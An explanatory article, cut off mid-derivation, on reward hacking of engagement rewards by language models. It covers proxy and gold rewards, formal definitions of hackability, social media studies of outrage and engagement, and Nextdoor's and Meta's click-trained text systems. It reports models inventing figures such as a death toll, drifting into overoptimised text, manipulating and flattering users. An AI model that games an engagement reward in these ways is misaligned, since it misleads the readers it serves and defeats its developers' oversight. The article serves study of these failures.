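# Reward hacking of engagement metrics by language models, and how it changes with model size

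## What it means to hack an engagement reward

People click on, like, reply to and vote on what a language model writes, or they scroll past it. Developers can count those responses and use the counts to make the model write more of whatever drew them. If the text gets its extra clicks and likes by becoming false, abusive or manipulative, this is usually called reward hacking of engagement metrics. Researchers disagree about how often this happens and whether larger models do it more than smaller ones.

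Suppose a model writes two posts about a news article that reports at least 78 deaths in a bombing. One post repeats that figure and the other gives 80. Readers see both and more of them like the second, so the developer trains the model on it. Nobody asked for a false number, and the error could go unnoticed because the readers never saw the article and the developer looked only at which post won. If larger numbers keep winning over a thousand articles, the model will learn to supply them. The vote in this example is invented, but the numbers come from *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025), which trained a model on the choices of a simulated social media audience. The trained model's post about a bombing in Quetta gave 80 deaths, while the article reported at least 78.

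### Policies, rewards and size

Researchers call the model that writes the posts the policy, a term from reinforcement learning. In this branch of machine learning, a system learns from scores, called rewards, instead of worked examples. In the bombing example, the winning post gets one point and the losing post gets none. Fine-tuning adjusts the parameters of a model that can already write, here to make the winning post more probable. Parameters are the internal numbers that determine a model's output, and model size is the number of parameters. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used models with 3 million (3M) to 6 billion (6B) parameters. The two models that El and Zou fine-tuned have 8B each.

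Developers can rarely compute a reward that measures what people actually want. A news outlet may want its readers to be well informed, but it can't easily measure that, so it counts likes instead. Likes are then its proxy reward, a measurable score that stands in for the goal. To test whether optimizing the proxy helped, an experimenter needs another score to treat as the truth, called the gold reward. Human judgements could serve this purpose, but these experiments need so many that collecting them is expensive. Gao and colleagues instead used a large reward model (a model that predicts which of two answers a person would prefer) as the gold standard, and trained smaller reward models to imitate it. A reward is called gold because of its role in the experiment, and it can still be a poor guide to what people want.

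### A hacked reward and a broken vase

"Hacking a reward" can refer to two different failures, reward hacking and side effects. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) illustrates reward hacking with an office-cleaning robot that is rewarded for an environment free of messes. The robot might disable its own vision so that it never finds any, which would earn it a perfect score while the office stayed filthy. A side effect can occur even when the robot does its task. For example, a robot rewarded for moving a box across a room might deliver the box and score highly but knock over a vase on the way, because the reward didn't account for the vase.

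Posts can fail in both ways. Suppose an outlet counts likes because it wants informed readers. If its posts gain likes but leave readers believing the wrong death toll, the proxy has risen while the quality behind it has fallen. Overoptimisation is the stage of training at which this happens. Another site may want the likes themselves and get them from increasingly abusive posts. The proxy and the goal have then risen together, while something outside both has got worse.

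When an operator really does want engagement, an engagement reward produces side effects. A company that sells advertising loses nothing when its product gets more of people's attention. Side effects are harder to fix than a hacked reward because the harm falls mostly on other people, whereas an operator with a hacked reward has a failing product and every reason to repair it. Amodei and colleagues compare side effects to negative externalities, the economists' term for costs that fall on people outside a transaction. El and Zou likewise describe the social cost of engagement-seeking models as a market failure.

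The same training run can count as reward hacking or as a source of side effects, depending on whose goal you use. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes a recommendation system whose designer cares about advertising revenue (which follows clicks or watch time), the quality of engagement, the diversity of the content, and the well-being of the community. Because attention and screen space are limited, the squares of the four quantities can add up to no more than 100. If none of them can drop below zero, the highest possible total is 20, with 5 of each. Diversity and well-being are hard to measure, so the designer tells the system to maximise only revenue and engagement quality. The system raises each of those to about 7.1 and lets the others fall to zero. Its own score rises from 10 to 14.1, while the designer's total falls from 20 to 14.1. This is reward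 hacking for a designer who wanted all four, but an owner who only wanted revenue and engagement quality has what they asked for, and the lost diversity and well-being are side effects.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if a system like this settles down at all, every quantity missing from its reward ends up at its minimum. If some unmeasured quantity were still above its minimum, the system could give up a little of it to get more of something it does measure, so it would not yet have settled. The argument depends on the assumption that the quantities compete for one limited resource. That seems right for slots on a screen, but it is much less obvious for the civility of a post. A post needn't be rude to be interesting, and whether rudeness increases likes has to be tested by experiment.

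Reward hacking can also hurt an operator who wants only engagement. Real clicks arrive slowly, so developers often optimise a prediction of them, from a reward model or a simulated audience. Text can score well with the predictor but fail to engage real people. The same text may also be more toxic, so both failures can appear in one experiment, and the literature doesn't always distinguish them. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, use "reward hacking" for the undesirable outcomes of optimising any misspecified objective, a definition that also covers the vase example.

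### Toxic, false, manipulative, flattering

Most experiments in this area measure only one kind of bad text, so it is easy to credit a study with a finding it didn't make.

Toxicity is rude, hateful, threatening or abusive language, as rated by people or by a classifier (a program that sorts text into categories). It is broader than hate speech, which attacks people for characteristics such as religion or ethnicity. The standard classifier for nearly a decade has been Perspective API, a free service from Google's Jigsaw unit. Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as a "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" one that is likely to make people leave a discussion. A reward for engagement would weed out toxic text if such text always drove people away, but the same text can repel some readers and hold others. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) object in *Bye Bye Perspective API* that the evidence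 often points to the opposite effect from the one in Jigsaw's definition, and cite an experiment in which removing toxic posts from people's feeds cut the time they spent there.

Toxicity scores also change over time, because Jigsaw retrained the classifier over the years without publishing a log of the changes. Hartmann and colleagues report that when researchers ran a widely used set of prompts through a later version, the number it marked as toxic fell by 49%. A researcher can therefore compare two models scored in the same week, but not scores from papers published several years apart. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as the last day of service, after which nobody will be able to redo the old scores.

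Disinformation is a matter of truth, not politeness. The European Commission's *online disinformation* page defines it as false or misleading content spread to deceive or for economic or political gain. Such content spread without harmful intent is misinformation. Intent is an odd thing to look for in a language model, so experimenters look for something they can count. El and Zou test whether a post contains numbers that its source does not. This test catches the invented 80, but it would also flag a correct figure from another source and miss a false claim that had no number in it.

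Whether a text is manipulative depends on how it changes someone's mind. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) contrasts manipulation with rational persuasion, which offers facts and reasons that a person can examine. Manipulation deliberately bypasses or weakens the person's ability to reason. Deception is a special case, but a writer can also manipulate with true statements, for instance by telling readers that anyone who scrolls past a post about a bombing must not care about the dead. Rewarding engagement can create an incentive to manipulate. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) gives the example of a recommendation system that has an incentive to influence its users because it may perform better when they are predictable.

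Flattery matters most when the audience is one person talking to a chat assistant. Researchers call it sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement with the user or excessive praise. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) shows that the two can be separated. If a user believes that 18 minus 12 is 5, a model that can otherwise give the right answer may agree, call the user brilliant, or do both. By adding to the model's internal activity along particular directions, Vennemeyer and colleagues could increase false agreement while barely changing praise, and vice versa. A remedy for one may therefore have no effect on the other.

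A post can be inaccurate or toxic without being both. A polite post with the wrong death toll, for example, will pass a toxicity classifier. So evidence that training on likes makes a model invent numbers is only weak evidence that it makes the model toxic. None of the tests in El and Zou measures toxicity.

### Goodhart's law and the hackable reward

Goodhart's law is usually stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." It is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about British monetary policy in 1975. The simplest cause is noise. Suppose a post's score is its real quality plus luck, and the two vary by the same amount. A post that scores two points above average is then, on average, only one point better than average, because picking high scores favours lucky posts as well as good ones. Gao and colleagues find that quality in this case still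 rises with the score, only more slowly than the score suggests, so a fall in quality must have another cause. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) attributes it to hard optimisation pushing the model towards kinds of text that were rare in the data behind the score. In such text, surface features that used to accompany quality no longer do.

Goodhart's law applies to reward hacking, where a measure stops tracking the goal once it is optimized. It does not apply to side effects, such as a robot breaking a vase while carrying out its task. If an operator wants likes, abusive posts are a side effect, because the number of likes remains an excellent measure of success however abusive the posts become.

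A formal definition makes the same point more sharply. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, define hackability as a relation between two rewards. Imagine a plain policy and a lurid one. If the lurid policy earns more likes on average and the plain policy leaves readers better informed, then "likes" and "informed readers" are a hackable pair. In symbols, with J for a policy's average reward, the pair is hackable if two such policies exist with

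J_likes(plain) < J_likes(lurid) and J_informed(plain) > J_informed(lurid).

If no two policies anywhere produce such a disagreement, the pair is unhackable, and raising one reward can never lower the other.

A reward can leave something out and still not be hackable. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that either cleans or skips each of three equally important rooms. A reward for cleaning the attic and the bedroom, but not the kitchen, is safe because no choice of rooms scores better on it while being worse overall. A reward for cleaning only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen.

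That safety depends on the robot choosing deterministically, whereas language models pick their words partly at random. Skalse and colleagues prove that when a policy can mix its behaviour in any proportion, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them is constant. For example, suppose three kinds of post earn 0, 1.5 and 2 in likes, and 0, 1 and 2 in real value, so both scales rank them in the same order. A policy that writes the best kind 60% of the time and the worst kind 40% of the time averages 1.2 on both scales. Compared with a policy that always writes the middle kind, it scores higher on value (1.2 to 1) but lower on likes (1.2 to 1.5), so the pair of rewards is hackable.

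A proxy can be hackable under Skalse and colleagues' definition and still be harmless. If the best kind of post also gets the most likes, a model that fully optimised for likes would write that kind of post every time. Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is arguably too strict, and that "hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking". Whether a policy goes wrong depends on where it starts and which way training pushes it. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw and colleagues, 2024) therefore defines hacking relative to a starting policy. The proxy must correlate with the true reward under that policy, and hacking has occurred when optimising the proxy leaves the true reward lower than it was at the start. This definition suits fine-tuning because the model from before fine-tuning is still available for comparison.

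Both definitions require someone to specify the true reward first. If an operator specifies likes and optimises for likes, the two rewards are identical and there is nothing to hack. If the operator specifies civility instead, the same training may qualify as reward hacking. Whether engagement is a hackable reward therefore depends on what it is supposed to be a proxy for.

### From the audience to the side effect

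The process starts when people click, like or vote, or when a judge (a person or another model) picks the better of two texts. The developer turns those choices into a score for each text. An optimiser then either fine-tunes the policy towards what scored well or has it write several candidates and keeps the highest-scoring one. This changes the text's length, tone, accuracy or all of these, and some of the changes are side effects that the score didn't measure.

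Optimising for engagement can go wrong at any step. The audience may prefer outrage, the score may misrepresent what the audience preferred, and the optimiser may raise the score beyond the range where it is reliable. Model size can also matter at several steps, because the writer and the judge are often both language models. An experiment with a larger writer therefore tests something different from an experiment with a larger judge.

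## What engagement signals reward, and how companies have used them

Training a language model on clicks or likes rewards hostile text only if hostile text earns more of them. Most of the evidence on whether it does comes from social media, where people write the posts and software decides which ones to show. Researchers have counted the shares of millions of posts, compared feeds that rank by engagement with feeds that don't, and hidden toxic posts in volunteers' feeds to see whether the volunteers would spend less time online. Hostile posts tend to get more engagement, but the effect is often small, differs between platforms, and depends on whether the platform counts likes or replies.

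Nextdoor and Meta have used clicks to decide what a language model writes. Both companies reported more engagement but did not report whether the text had become less accurate or more manipulative.

### Naming the other side

Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden (2021), in *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media*, analysed 2.7 million Facebook and Twitter posts by US news outlets and members of Congress. They counted the words in each post that referred to the political out-group, such as "Republicans" or "Trump" in a Democratic senator's post. They then estimated how shares changed with each extra out-group word, controlling for factors such as follower count and whether the post had a link or picture.

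On average, each word about the other side raised the odds of a share by about 67%. The increase ranged from 29% for conservative news outlets to 180% for Republican members of Congress, both on Twitter. Emotional language mattered much less. Among the news outlets, each word of moral outrage or similar feeling was associated with 10 to 17% more shares, and each ordinary negative word usually with 5 to 8% more.

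A post can name an opponent without abusing them. One of the most-shared Facebook posts from liberal outlets, for example, simply announced that President Trump had been impeached. News like that would spread widely however politely an outlet reported it, and no outlet could report it without naming him. Readers' reactions are better evidence of hostility. For liberal outlets, each out-group word multiplied the number of "angry" reactions by 3.3 and the number of "haha" reactions by 2.9. For conservative outlets, the figures were 1.8 and 2.5. Readers were responding with anger and mockery, though we can't tell from the study whether a ruder version of the same post would have done better.

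The pattern also changes with the news. *Ingroup solidarity drives social media engagement after political crises* covers posts by partisan accounts around Joe Biden's withdrawal from the presidential race and the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump, both in July 2024. Hostility to the other side was ordinarily the best predictor of engagement for both parties, but right after a threat to a party's own leader, expressions of solidarity within that party became significantly more predictive. A reward model trained on clicks from June would therefore have been partly out of date by the end of July.

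### What an engagement ranking selects

Counting shares doesn't show whether people see angry posts because software promotes them or because they follow angry accounts. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) separated these two causes in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. In February 2023 they recruited 806 Twitter users and collected two sets of tweets for each. One set was the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking algorithm would have shown, based on its predictions of what that user would retweet, reply to or linger on. The other was the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then rated all the tweets in random order, without being told which set each came from.

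The algorithm's tweets expressed 0.47 standard deviations more anger. (A standard deviation measures how widely ratings are spread. If they follow a bell curve, a shift of 0.47 moves an average tweet above about two thirds of the others.) The tweets were also more partisan and more hostile to the other side, by 0.24 standard deviations each. Among political tweets alone, the difference in anger was 0.75 standard deviations. Users said the algorithm's tweets made them feel worse about their political opponents. They also said the tweets made them angrier, sadder and more anxious, but a little happier too, so the ranking seems to favour strong feeling, and anger most of all.

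Milli and colleagues also asked people whether they wanted to see tweets like these. If a platform's goal is to show people what they would ask for, engagement is its proxy reward, and the survey answers can serve as the gold reward. Twitter's internal tests had already shown that people spend more time on the site with the algorithm than without it. In the survey, users liked the algorithm's selection very slightly more over all tweets (by 0.06 standard deviations), but they liked its selection of political tweets less (by 0.18). The same ranking can therefore look like a modest success over a whole feed and still look like reward hacking on political tweets.

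Milli and colleagues tested ranking tweets by what people say they want instead of by engagement. From the roughly twenty tweets that each person had rated, they kept the ten that the person valued most. The resulting feed was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, but nearly all of the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common as before. Apparently, even people who stop to think about their preferences like to see their opponents insulted, or at least don't mind it. But about half of the available tweets had come from the engagement ranking, so there may have been few civil posts from opponents to choose.

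These results come from one company's algorithm in one month. A team led by William Brady built its own feeds on Bluesky, a social network that lets outsiders do this, and randomly assigned 2,000 American users to them for eight weeks around the 2024 presidential election. According to Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026), the engagement-based feed contained roughly 37% more moral outrage and political content before the election, and nearly 80% more after it, than a feed that put the newest posts first. The participants' own posting, liking and sharing did not change significantly, so the extra outrage came from the posts the software selected and not from any measurable change in the participants.

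A third feed in the same experiment showed fewer toxic posts and fewer posts from people who post constantly. In a survey after the election, its users reported enjoying Bluesky more than users of the engagement feed did. A platform that sells advertising by the view might still prefer the engagement feed because it keeps people arguing.

### Replies and likes

People mostly like posts they agree with, but they often reply to posts they disagree with. Ziv Epstein and colleagues studied this difference in September and October 2024 by asking 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter) about their values and recording their feeds with a browser extension. According to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), posts from accounts that users followed reflected the users' values, while posts that the algorithm was more likely to amplify tended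 to conflict with them. Users engaged with posts they disagreed with mainly by replying. Replies made up only 6.8% of all interactions, but the algorithm appeared to learn more from them than from more common signals.

The study is observational, so it can't prove that replies caused the mismatch, but a later account by Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, is consistent with that explanation. Bier wrote in August 2026 that the software's prediction of whether a user would reply had been the largest cause of people seeing ragebait (posts designed to make people angry), and that the company knew angry replies were bringing users more of it. X then multiplied the weight of that prediction by 15 for posts from friends. Bier said this cut ragebait by an order of magnitude, or about 90%.

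If Bier is right, a platform can get rid of most of its ragebait and still rank by engagement. Anyone who trains a language model on an audience's responses also has to choose which responses to reward. A model rewarded for each reply has an incentive to start fights, and that incentive is much weaker if it is rewarded for each like instead.

### Hiding toxic posts

None of these studies shows that toxicity itself holds people's attention, because toxic posts may also be more topical or come from livelier writers. The most direct test is to remove toxic posts and see how people's behavior changes. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025), in *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, recruited 742 people who agreed to install a browser extension. For about half of them, the extension hid toxic text on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for six weeks, without telling them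 when the hiding began. It hid any post or comment that a classifier scored above 0.3, the level at which about three in ten people would call the text toxic.

The extension hid 7% of posts, comments and replies, and the average toxicity of what people saw fell by 73%. Users spent 1.3 fewer minutes a day on Facebook, a drop of 9%. They also saw 27% fewer advertisements on Facebook and 6% fewer on Twitter. A combined index of engagement across all three sites fell slightly, by 0.054 standard deviations. Users spent part of the lost time on other websites, mainly other social media such as Reddit, where the extension did nothing. A company that hides toxic content on its own site may therefore lose some of its audience to one that doesn't.

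People who saw less toxicity also wrote less of it. The average toxicity of their posts and comments fell by 30% on Facebook and 25% on Twitter. If a developer repeatedly retrains a model on what its audience writes and rewards, toxic text from the model could make the next round of responses more toxic too.

Removing anything from a carefully tuned feed might make it duller, so Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues ran a second experiment without such a feed. They showed 4,120 people posts in a survey and varied how toxic the posts were. People who saw more toxic posts were 6.1 percentage points more likely to click through to the comments, an increase of 18%, although clicking took time and earned them nothing.

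The researchers also asked how much money people would need to read similar posts again. People seemed to want more for hateful posts than for neutral ones. Profanity made no clear difference to the amount, and people found profane posts more entertaining than cleaner versions. A reward that counts clicks treats a click on a hateful post the same as a click on a profane one, even though the person who clicked on the hateful post may wish it hadn't been there.

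Kalra (2025) replaced the ranking algorithm with randomly chosen posts in an experiment on 8 million users of an Indian platform similar to TikTok. Exposure to toxic content, here hateful posts about minority groups, fell by 27%, and use of the platform fell by 35%. Random posts are a worse match for all of a person's interests, so most of the fall in use may have nothing to do with hate. The experiment shows the effect of dropping personal recommendations altogether, but it provides little evidence about the effect of removing only toxic posts.

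### Evidence against a simple trade-off

Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, found that less divisive feeds don't always lose people's attention. They randomly assigned 9,386 people to their usual feeds or to one of five alternatives, which a browser extension delivered on Facebook, Reddit and X for up to six months. One alternative promoted posts that showed compassion, curiosity or reasoning. Another did this and also demoted insults, attacks on people's identity and moral outrage. The other three respectively added news from credible outlets, posts that challenged political stereotypes, and political posts that a language model predicted both Republicans and Democrats would find valuable.

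Taking the five alternative rankings together, time spent fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 on X. Four of the five appeared to increase time on X, including the one that demoted toxic posts. Stray and colleagues conclude that X's ranking was not the best available trade-off between the good of society and the good of the business, since a different ranking could improve both.

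If that is right, a hostile feed sometimes does a poor job of maximising engagement, and a language model under the same kind of reward might find civil text that does better. The alternative feeds aren't a clean test of toxicity, however, because most of them worked by adding or promoting other material. People also reported slightly worse experiences overall, mainly because of the feeds that added news or challenged stereotypes. Time spent and satisfaction moved in opposite directions on X, as they had for political tweets in Milli and colleagues' study, but this time people spent more time on the less divisive feeds and liked them less.

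A further experiment suggests that toxic posts may do some good for the people who read them. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues (2026), in *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health*, hid toxic posts from some of 664 desktop users for six weeks. Those users' symptoms of anxiety and depression worsened by 0.15 standard deviations, and the share with at least moderate symptoms rose by 12 percentage points. Hiding a similar number of posts at random had no such effect. The users who were shown fewer toxic posts also reported feeling lonelier.

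The researchers think that the hidden posts had shown people what their friends and political allies were talking about. This would explain why the harm was greater for people who got more of their feed from peers than from celebrities and organisations, and close to zero for people who mainly used Reddit, which is organised around topics. A toxic post by a language model would probably not offer this benefit, because no friend wrote it. But the finding does weaken the argument that people who engage with toxic posts are merely being tricked.

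All of this evidence concerns ranking algorithms, which choose among posts that people have already written. Language models can write new insults, but developers usually train them to be polite before anyone optimises them for clicks, so they may rarely produce hostile drafts that the reward could reinforce. It is hard to guess from social media data which of these differences matters more, but companies that reward language models for engagement could find out.

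### Subject lines at Nextdoor

Nextdoor, a social network for neighbourhoods, emails its users single posts they might want to read. It used to take the subject line from the first few words of the post, which preserved the writer's own words but produced a lot of subject lines like "Good morning neighbors." *Let AI Entertain You* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2023) describes how the company tried to improve the subject lines with ChatGPT.

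At first, ChatGPT did worse than the old rule. For a post about a petition in Papillion, Nebraska, ChatGPT wrote "Support backyard chickens in Papillion, NE!" The old rule gave "There is a petition in Papillion to try and get", which breaks off before the reader learns what the petition is for. ChatGPT's line got 56% as many clicks per email. Zeng and colleagues suggest that it looked like marketing. Another possible reason is that people who didn't care about chickens could tell from the line that they had no need to open the post, in which case leaving information out can increase clicks.

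Nextdoor then built a system in which ChatGPT proposes a subject line and a reward model decides whether to use it. To get training data, the company sent the same post to two groups of users, one with ChatGPT's line and the other with the rule's. ChatGPT's line won if its click rate was more than 10% higher than the rule's, and lost if it was more than 10% lower. The researchers threw out closer results and posts with fewer than 300 emails, because luck could have decided those. ChatGPT's line won 40% of the roughly 50,000 comparisons that remained.

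They used these to fine-tune a small version of GPT-3 to answer "yes" or "no" when given a post and a subject line. A line's score rose with the probability the model gave to "yes". On pairs with a known winner, the model scored the winner higher 67% of the time. GPT-3.5, a general-purpose model without this training, did so 42.5% of the time, which is worse than chance. The researchers also fine-tuned a larger GPT-3 model as the judge, but it predicted clicks no better than the small one.

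When a new post came in, the system scored both lines and sent out the one with the higher score, which is best-of-n with two candidates. The reward model caught only 37% of the cases in which users preferred ChatGPT's line, but when it selected that line, users preferred it 67% of the time.

Nextdoor tested the system on live users and counted sessions, or visits to the site. When ChatGPT wrote every subject line from scratch, sessions fell by 6.5% compared with the old rule. Telling it to extract the most interesting part of the post reduced the loss to 2.8%. Adding the reward model, which allowed the system to reject ChatGPT's lines, turned the loss into a gain of 1%. Weekly users also rose by 0.4% and advertising revenue by 1%.

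This pattern held in the company's other attempts. In *Large Language Models for Social Networks*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2024) used ChatGPT without a reward model to write push notifications. People opened these less often than notifications that just cut the post short. Among ChatGPT's notifications, extracts from the post did best, at 94% of the usual rate, and questions did worst, at 86%. Invitations to join Nextdoor also did no better when they included a ChatGPT summary of local discussions, revised by an editor.

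In the subject-line work, Zeng and colleagues had ChatGPT write up to five candidates for each post. The best candidate's average predicted-click score rose with each additional candidate, and was 42% higher with five than with one. But in a live test, choosing among more candidates brought no clear improvement over choosing between two. The researchers say the way they ran that test may have added noise, so the result is at most a hint that higher scores had stopped corresponding to more clicks.

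In the second, Nextdoor fine-tuned a small GPT-3 model to write the winning subject lines. The reward model scored its lines as equal to or better than the old rule's in 84% of cases, but most of those lines were identical to the ones the rule would have produced. The old rule had won 60% of the training comparisons, so the fine-tuned model had learned to copy the opening of the post. Nextdoor kept using ordinary ChatGPT to write the subject lines.

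Zeng and colleagues report sessions, weekly users and revenue, but not how often a subject line misled people about a post, or whether the chosen lines were more alarming than the ones they replaced. They say that extracting words from the post prevents ChatGPT from inventing things, which is plausible. They also say the reward model guards against misleading lines that look like clickbait, which is harder to accept because they trained it on clicks. If a misleading line draws clicks, the reward model will give it a high score, and the only remaining safeguard would be the instruction to extract words from the post.

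Their examples suggest that the reward model may favour alarming subject lines. It correctly preferred a line about a boyfriend who had left and taken the only car to "Good morning neighbors," and one about a condo fire to "Friends of ours!" For a health alert, it chose the rule's line over ChatGPT's clearer summary, which the researchers attributed to the urgency of the wording. Bad news may well be what neighbours most need to hear about, and in the first two cases the winning line was also more informative. Someone would have to rate a large sample of subject lines for alarm and accuracy to know how a year of this selection changes the emails that 85 million people receive.

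### Advertisements at Meta

Meta trained its model directly on clicks instead of filtering its output. The company offers advertisers a tool that suggests variations of an advertisement's text, and advertisers can run several at once. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a version called AdLlama. It started from Llama 2 Chat, an open 7B-parameter model that Meta had already fine-tuned to imitate good advertisements.

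The training data came from advertisers who had written several texts for the same advertisement before the tool existed. The picture, title and target audience stayed the same, so a difference in clicks could only come from the text or from luck. Meta collected about 7 million pairs of this kind and trained a reward model to give a higher score to the text with the higher click-through rate, which is the share of people shown an advertisement who click on it. The company then used reinforcement learning to make AdLlama write text with high scores. For each text, training tried to maximise

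predicted appeal − β × (distance from the starting model) − α × (length),

where β and α set the size of two penalties. The distance is the KL divergence, and penalising it discourages the model from drifting into strange language. Jiang and colleagues added the length penalty because the model tended to write longer and longer advertisements.

For ten weeks in early 2024, Meta gave AdLlama to about half of 34,849 US advertisers and the earlier imitation model to the rest. Together they created some 640,000 ad variations. Advertisers with AdLlama had a 6.7% higher click-through rate (about 3.3% rather than 3.1%). The estimate is fairly uncertain even with a test this large, since the reported standard error is compatible with an increase of anywhere from about 1% to 13%. Advertisers with AdLlama also created 18.5% more variations, so they seem to have liked what it wrote.

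Jiang and colleagues saw reward hacking while training a commercial system with a reward based on real click data. The reward model's score kept rising, but after a certain point the text became irrelevant or repetitive. They dealt with this overoptimisation by stopping training early. To choose the stopping point, they had a small number of people compare outputs and checked the scores against a second reward model, which was trained on different data and less likely to share the first one's mistakes.

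These checks protect Meta and its advertisers from text that nobody would click on, but they would not catch an advertisement that people click on because it exaggerates. Jiang and colleagues report clicks, views and the number of advertisements and variations, but nothing on false claims, manipulation, toxicity or complaints from people who saw the advertisements. They say a future version should also take into account creativity, the advertiser's instructions about tone, and the variety of advertisements on the platform.

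An advertiser has to approve each text before it runs. This protects against gibberish and probably against open abuse, but less against exaggeration, because the advertiser also gains from the extra clicks, though that gain may be smaller than it seems. Jiang and colleagues note that clicks are usually a proxy for purchases, which happen too rarely to make a good training signal. An advertisement that promised too much could raise clicks without raising sales, and the published results would look the same as if sales had risen.

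Neither company's results can show whether optimising for engagement made the text harmful. Visits could have risen by 1%, or clicks by 6.7%, because the model had become more helpful or because it had become slightly more misleading. To tell which, the companies would have needed people to check samples of text from before and after the optimisation against the posts or products they described.

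### How well the rewards predicted clicks

Meta's reward model picked the text with more clicks in only about 57% of pairs that it had not seen in training, compared with 50% for guessing. Nextdoor's got 67%, but Nextdoor had removed the pairs with close results. Some of the error is unavoidable because clicks are noisy. Meta accepted texts with as few as 2,000 views. At a click rate of 3%, such a text gets about 60 clicks, and chance alone typically shifts that number by seven or eight in either direction. One of two equally good texts can therefore easily appear better than the other.

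Even this weak reward raised real clicks, because a small advantage on each choice adds up over hundreds of thousands of advertisements. A weak reward also gives the model many opportunities to find text that the reward model overrates.

Jiang and colleagues also tried a simpler approach, training a reward model to predict each text's click rate directly. This model ranked similar texts less accurately. Click rates depend on the picture, the audience and the type of business, so an advertisement for a restaurant may get far more clicks than one for a house, however well either is written. Comparing two texts for the same advertisement removes these influences.

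## Turning pairwise judgements into scores

Comparing texts in pairs, as Meta did with clicks, also helps when the responses come from judges. Two readers may give the same post a 7 and a 5 out of 10 because they use the scale differently, but each can still say which of two posts they prefer. However, an optimiser usually needs a score for each text, and an experimenter often wants one for each model, so the choices must be converted into scores. Any distortion in that conversion becomes part of the reward.

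### Choosing and rating

For people, choosing does seem to be more reliable than rating. *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (Licht, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2017 study of political texts by Carlson and Montgomery, in which online workers repeatedly picked the more negative of two campaign advertisements. Their choices measured negativity more reliably than experts' direct ratings did.

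Licht and colleagues tested whether language models have the same difficulty with numbers. They had models rate texts from 1 to 9, using three collections of American political texts that people had already compared in pairs, including 935 campaign advertisements. The ratings bunched together. Llama 3.3 70B gave most of the advertisements either a 1 or an 8, so researchers could not use its ratings to distinguish between advertisements with the same score.

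Bunching has a cheap cure, however. Before a model writes a number, it assigns a probability to every number it could write. If it gives 60% to a 6 and 40% to an 8, a researcher can record the average, 6.8, instead of 6. With five worked examples in the prompt, models that rated texts this way did at least as well as models that chose between pairs, on all three collections. Qwen 2.5 72B's direct ratings of the advertisements had a rank correlation of 0.92 with the scores from human comparisons, while its pairwise choices reached 0.87. (A rank correlation of 1 means that two lists are in the same order, and 0 means that they are unrelated.)

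The case for pairwise judgements is strong when the judges are people and weaker when they are language models. Developers use them with both kinds of judge, partly because companies that sell access to models often reveal few or none of these probabilities.

Comparing every pair also takes many judgements, since 500 texts make 124,750 pairs. Liusie, Fathullah and colleagues (2024) found in *Efficient LLM Comparative Assessment* that with many candidate texts, as few as 2% of the comparisons could give scores about as good as the full set, provided that the calculation used the judge's probabilities and not just its verdicts.

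### The Bradley–Terry model

Most researchers convert choices into scores with a model that Ernst Zermelo introduced in 1929 and that Bradley and Terry rediscovered in 1952. Each text i has a score s_i, and the chance that i beats j depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s_i − s_j)))

Two texts with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning. A text that leads by 1 point has a 73% chance, and one that leads by 2 points has an 88% chance. Each extra point multiplies the odds of winning by about 2.7.

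The formula depends only on the gap between two scores, so adding 5 to every score doesn't change its predictions. Judgements can therefore determine only the differences between scores. To get specific values, researchers set one score, or the average score, to zero. A post that scores zero may still be excellent if the other posts in the pool are excellent too.

Suppose readers compare posts A, B and C, ten times per pair. A beats B 7–3, B beats C 7–3, and A beats C 8–2. For any set of scores we might try, the model gives these results a certain probability, known as the likelihood. If w_ij is the number of times i beat j, the likelihood (apart from a constant) is

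L = the product, over all i and j, of P(i beats j)^w_ij

The best-fitting scores are those that make L as large as possible. To find them, take the logarithm, which turns the product into a sum, and look for the point where its slope is zero in every direction. With n_ij for the number of times i and j met, the slope for post i is

(sum over j of w_ij) − (sum over j of n_ij × P(i beats j))

The first sum is the number of comparisons that post i won, and the second is the number the model predicts it would win. At the best fit, the two are equal for every post.

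In the example, A won 15 comparisons, B won 10 and C won 5. If B's score is zero, A and C must lie at equal distances on either side of it, because A is as far above ten wins as C is below. That leaves one equation:

10 × P(A beats B) + 10 × P(A beats C) = 15

The solution is a score of about 0.76 for A and −0.76 for C. With these scores, the model predicts that A beats B 6.8 times in ten and C 8.2 times in ten, a total of 15 wins. A actually won 7 and 8, so the fit isn't exact, but no other scores would make the results more probable.

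With hundreds of posts, a computer has to start from a guess and improve it. Zermelo's method works with strengths, π_i = exp(s_i), and repeatedly replaces each one:

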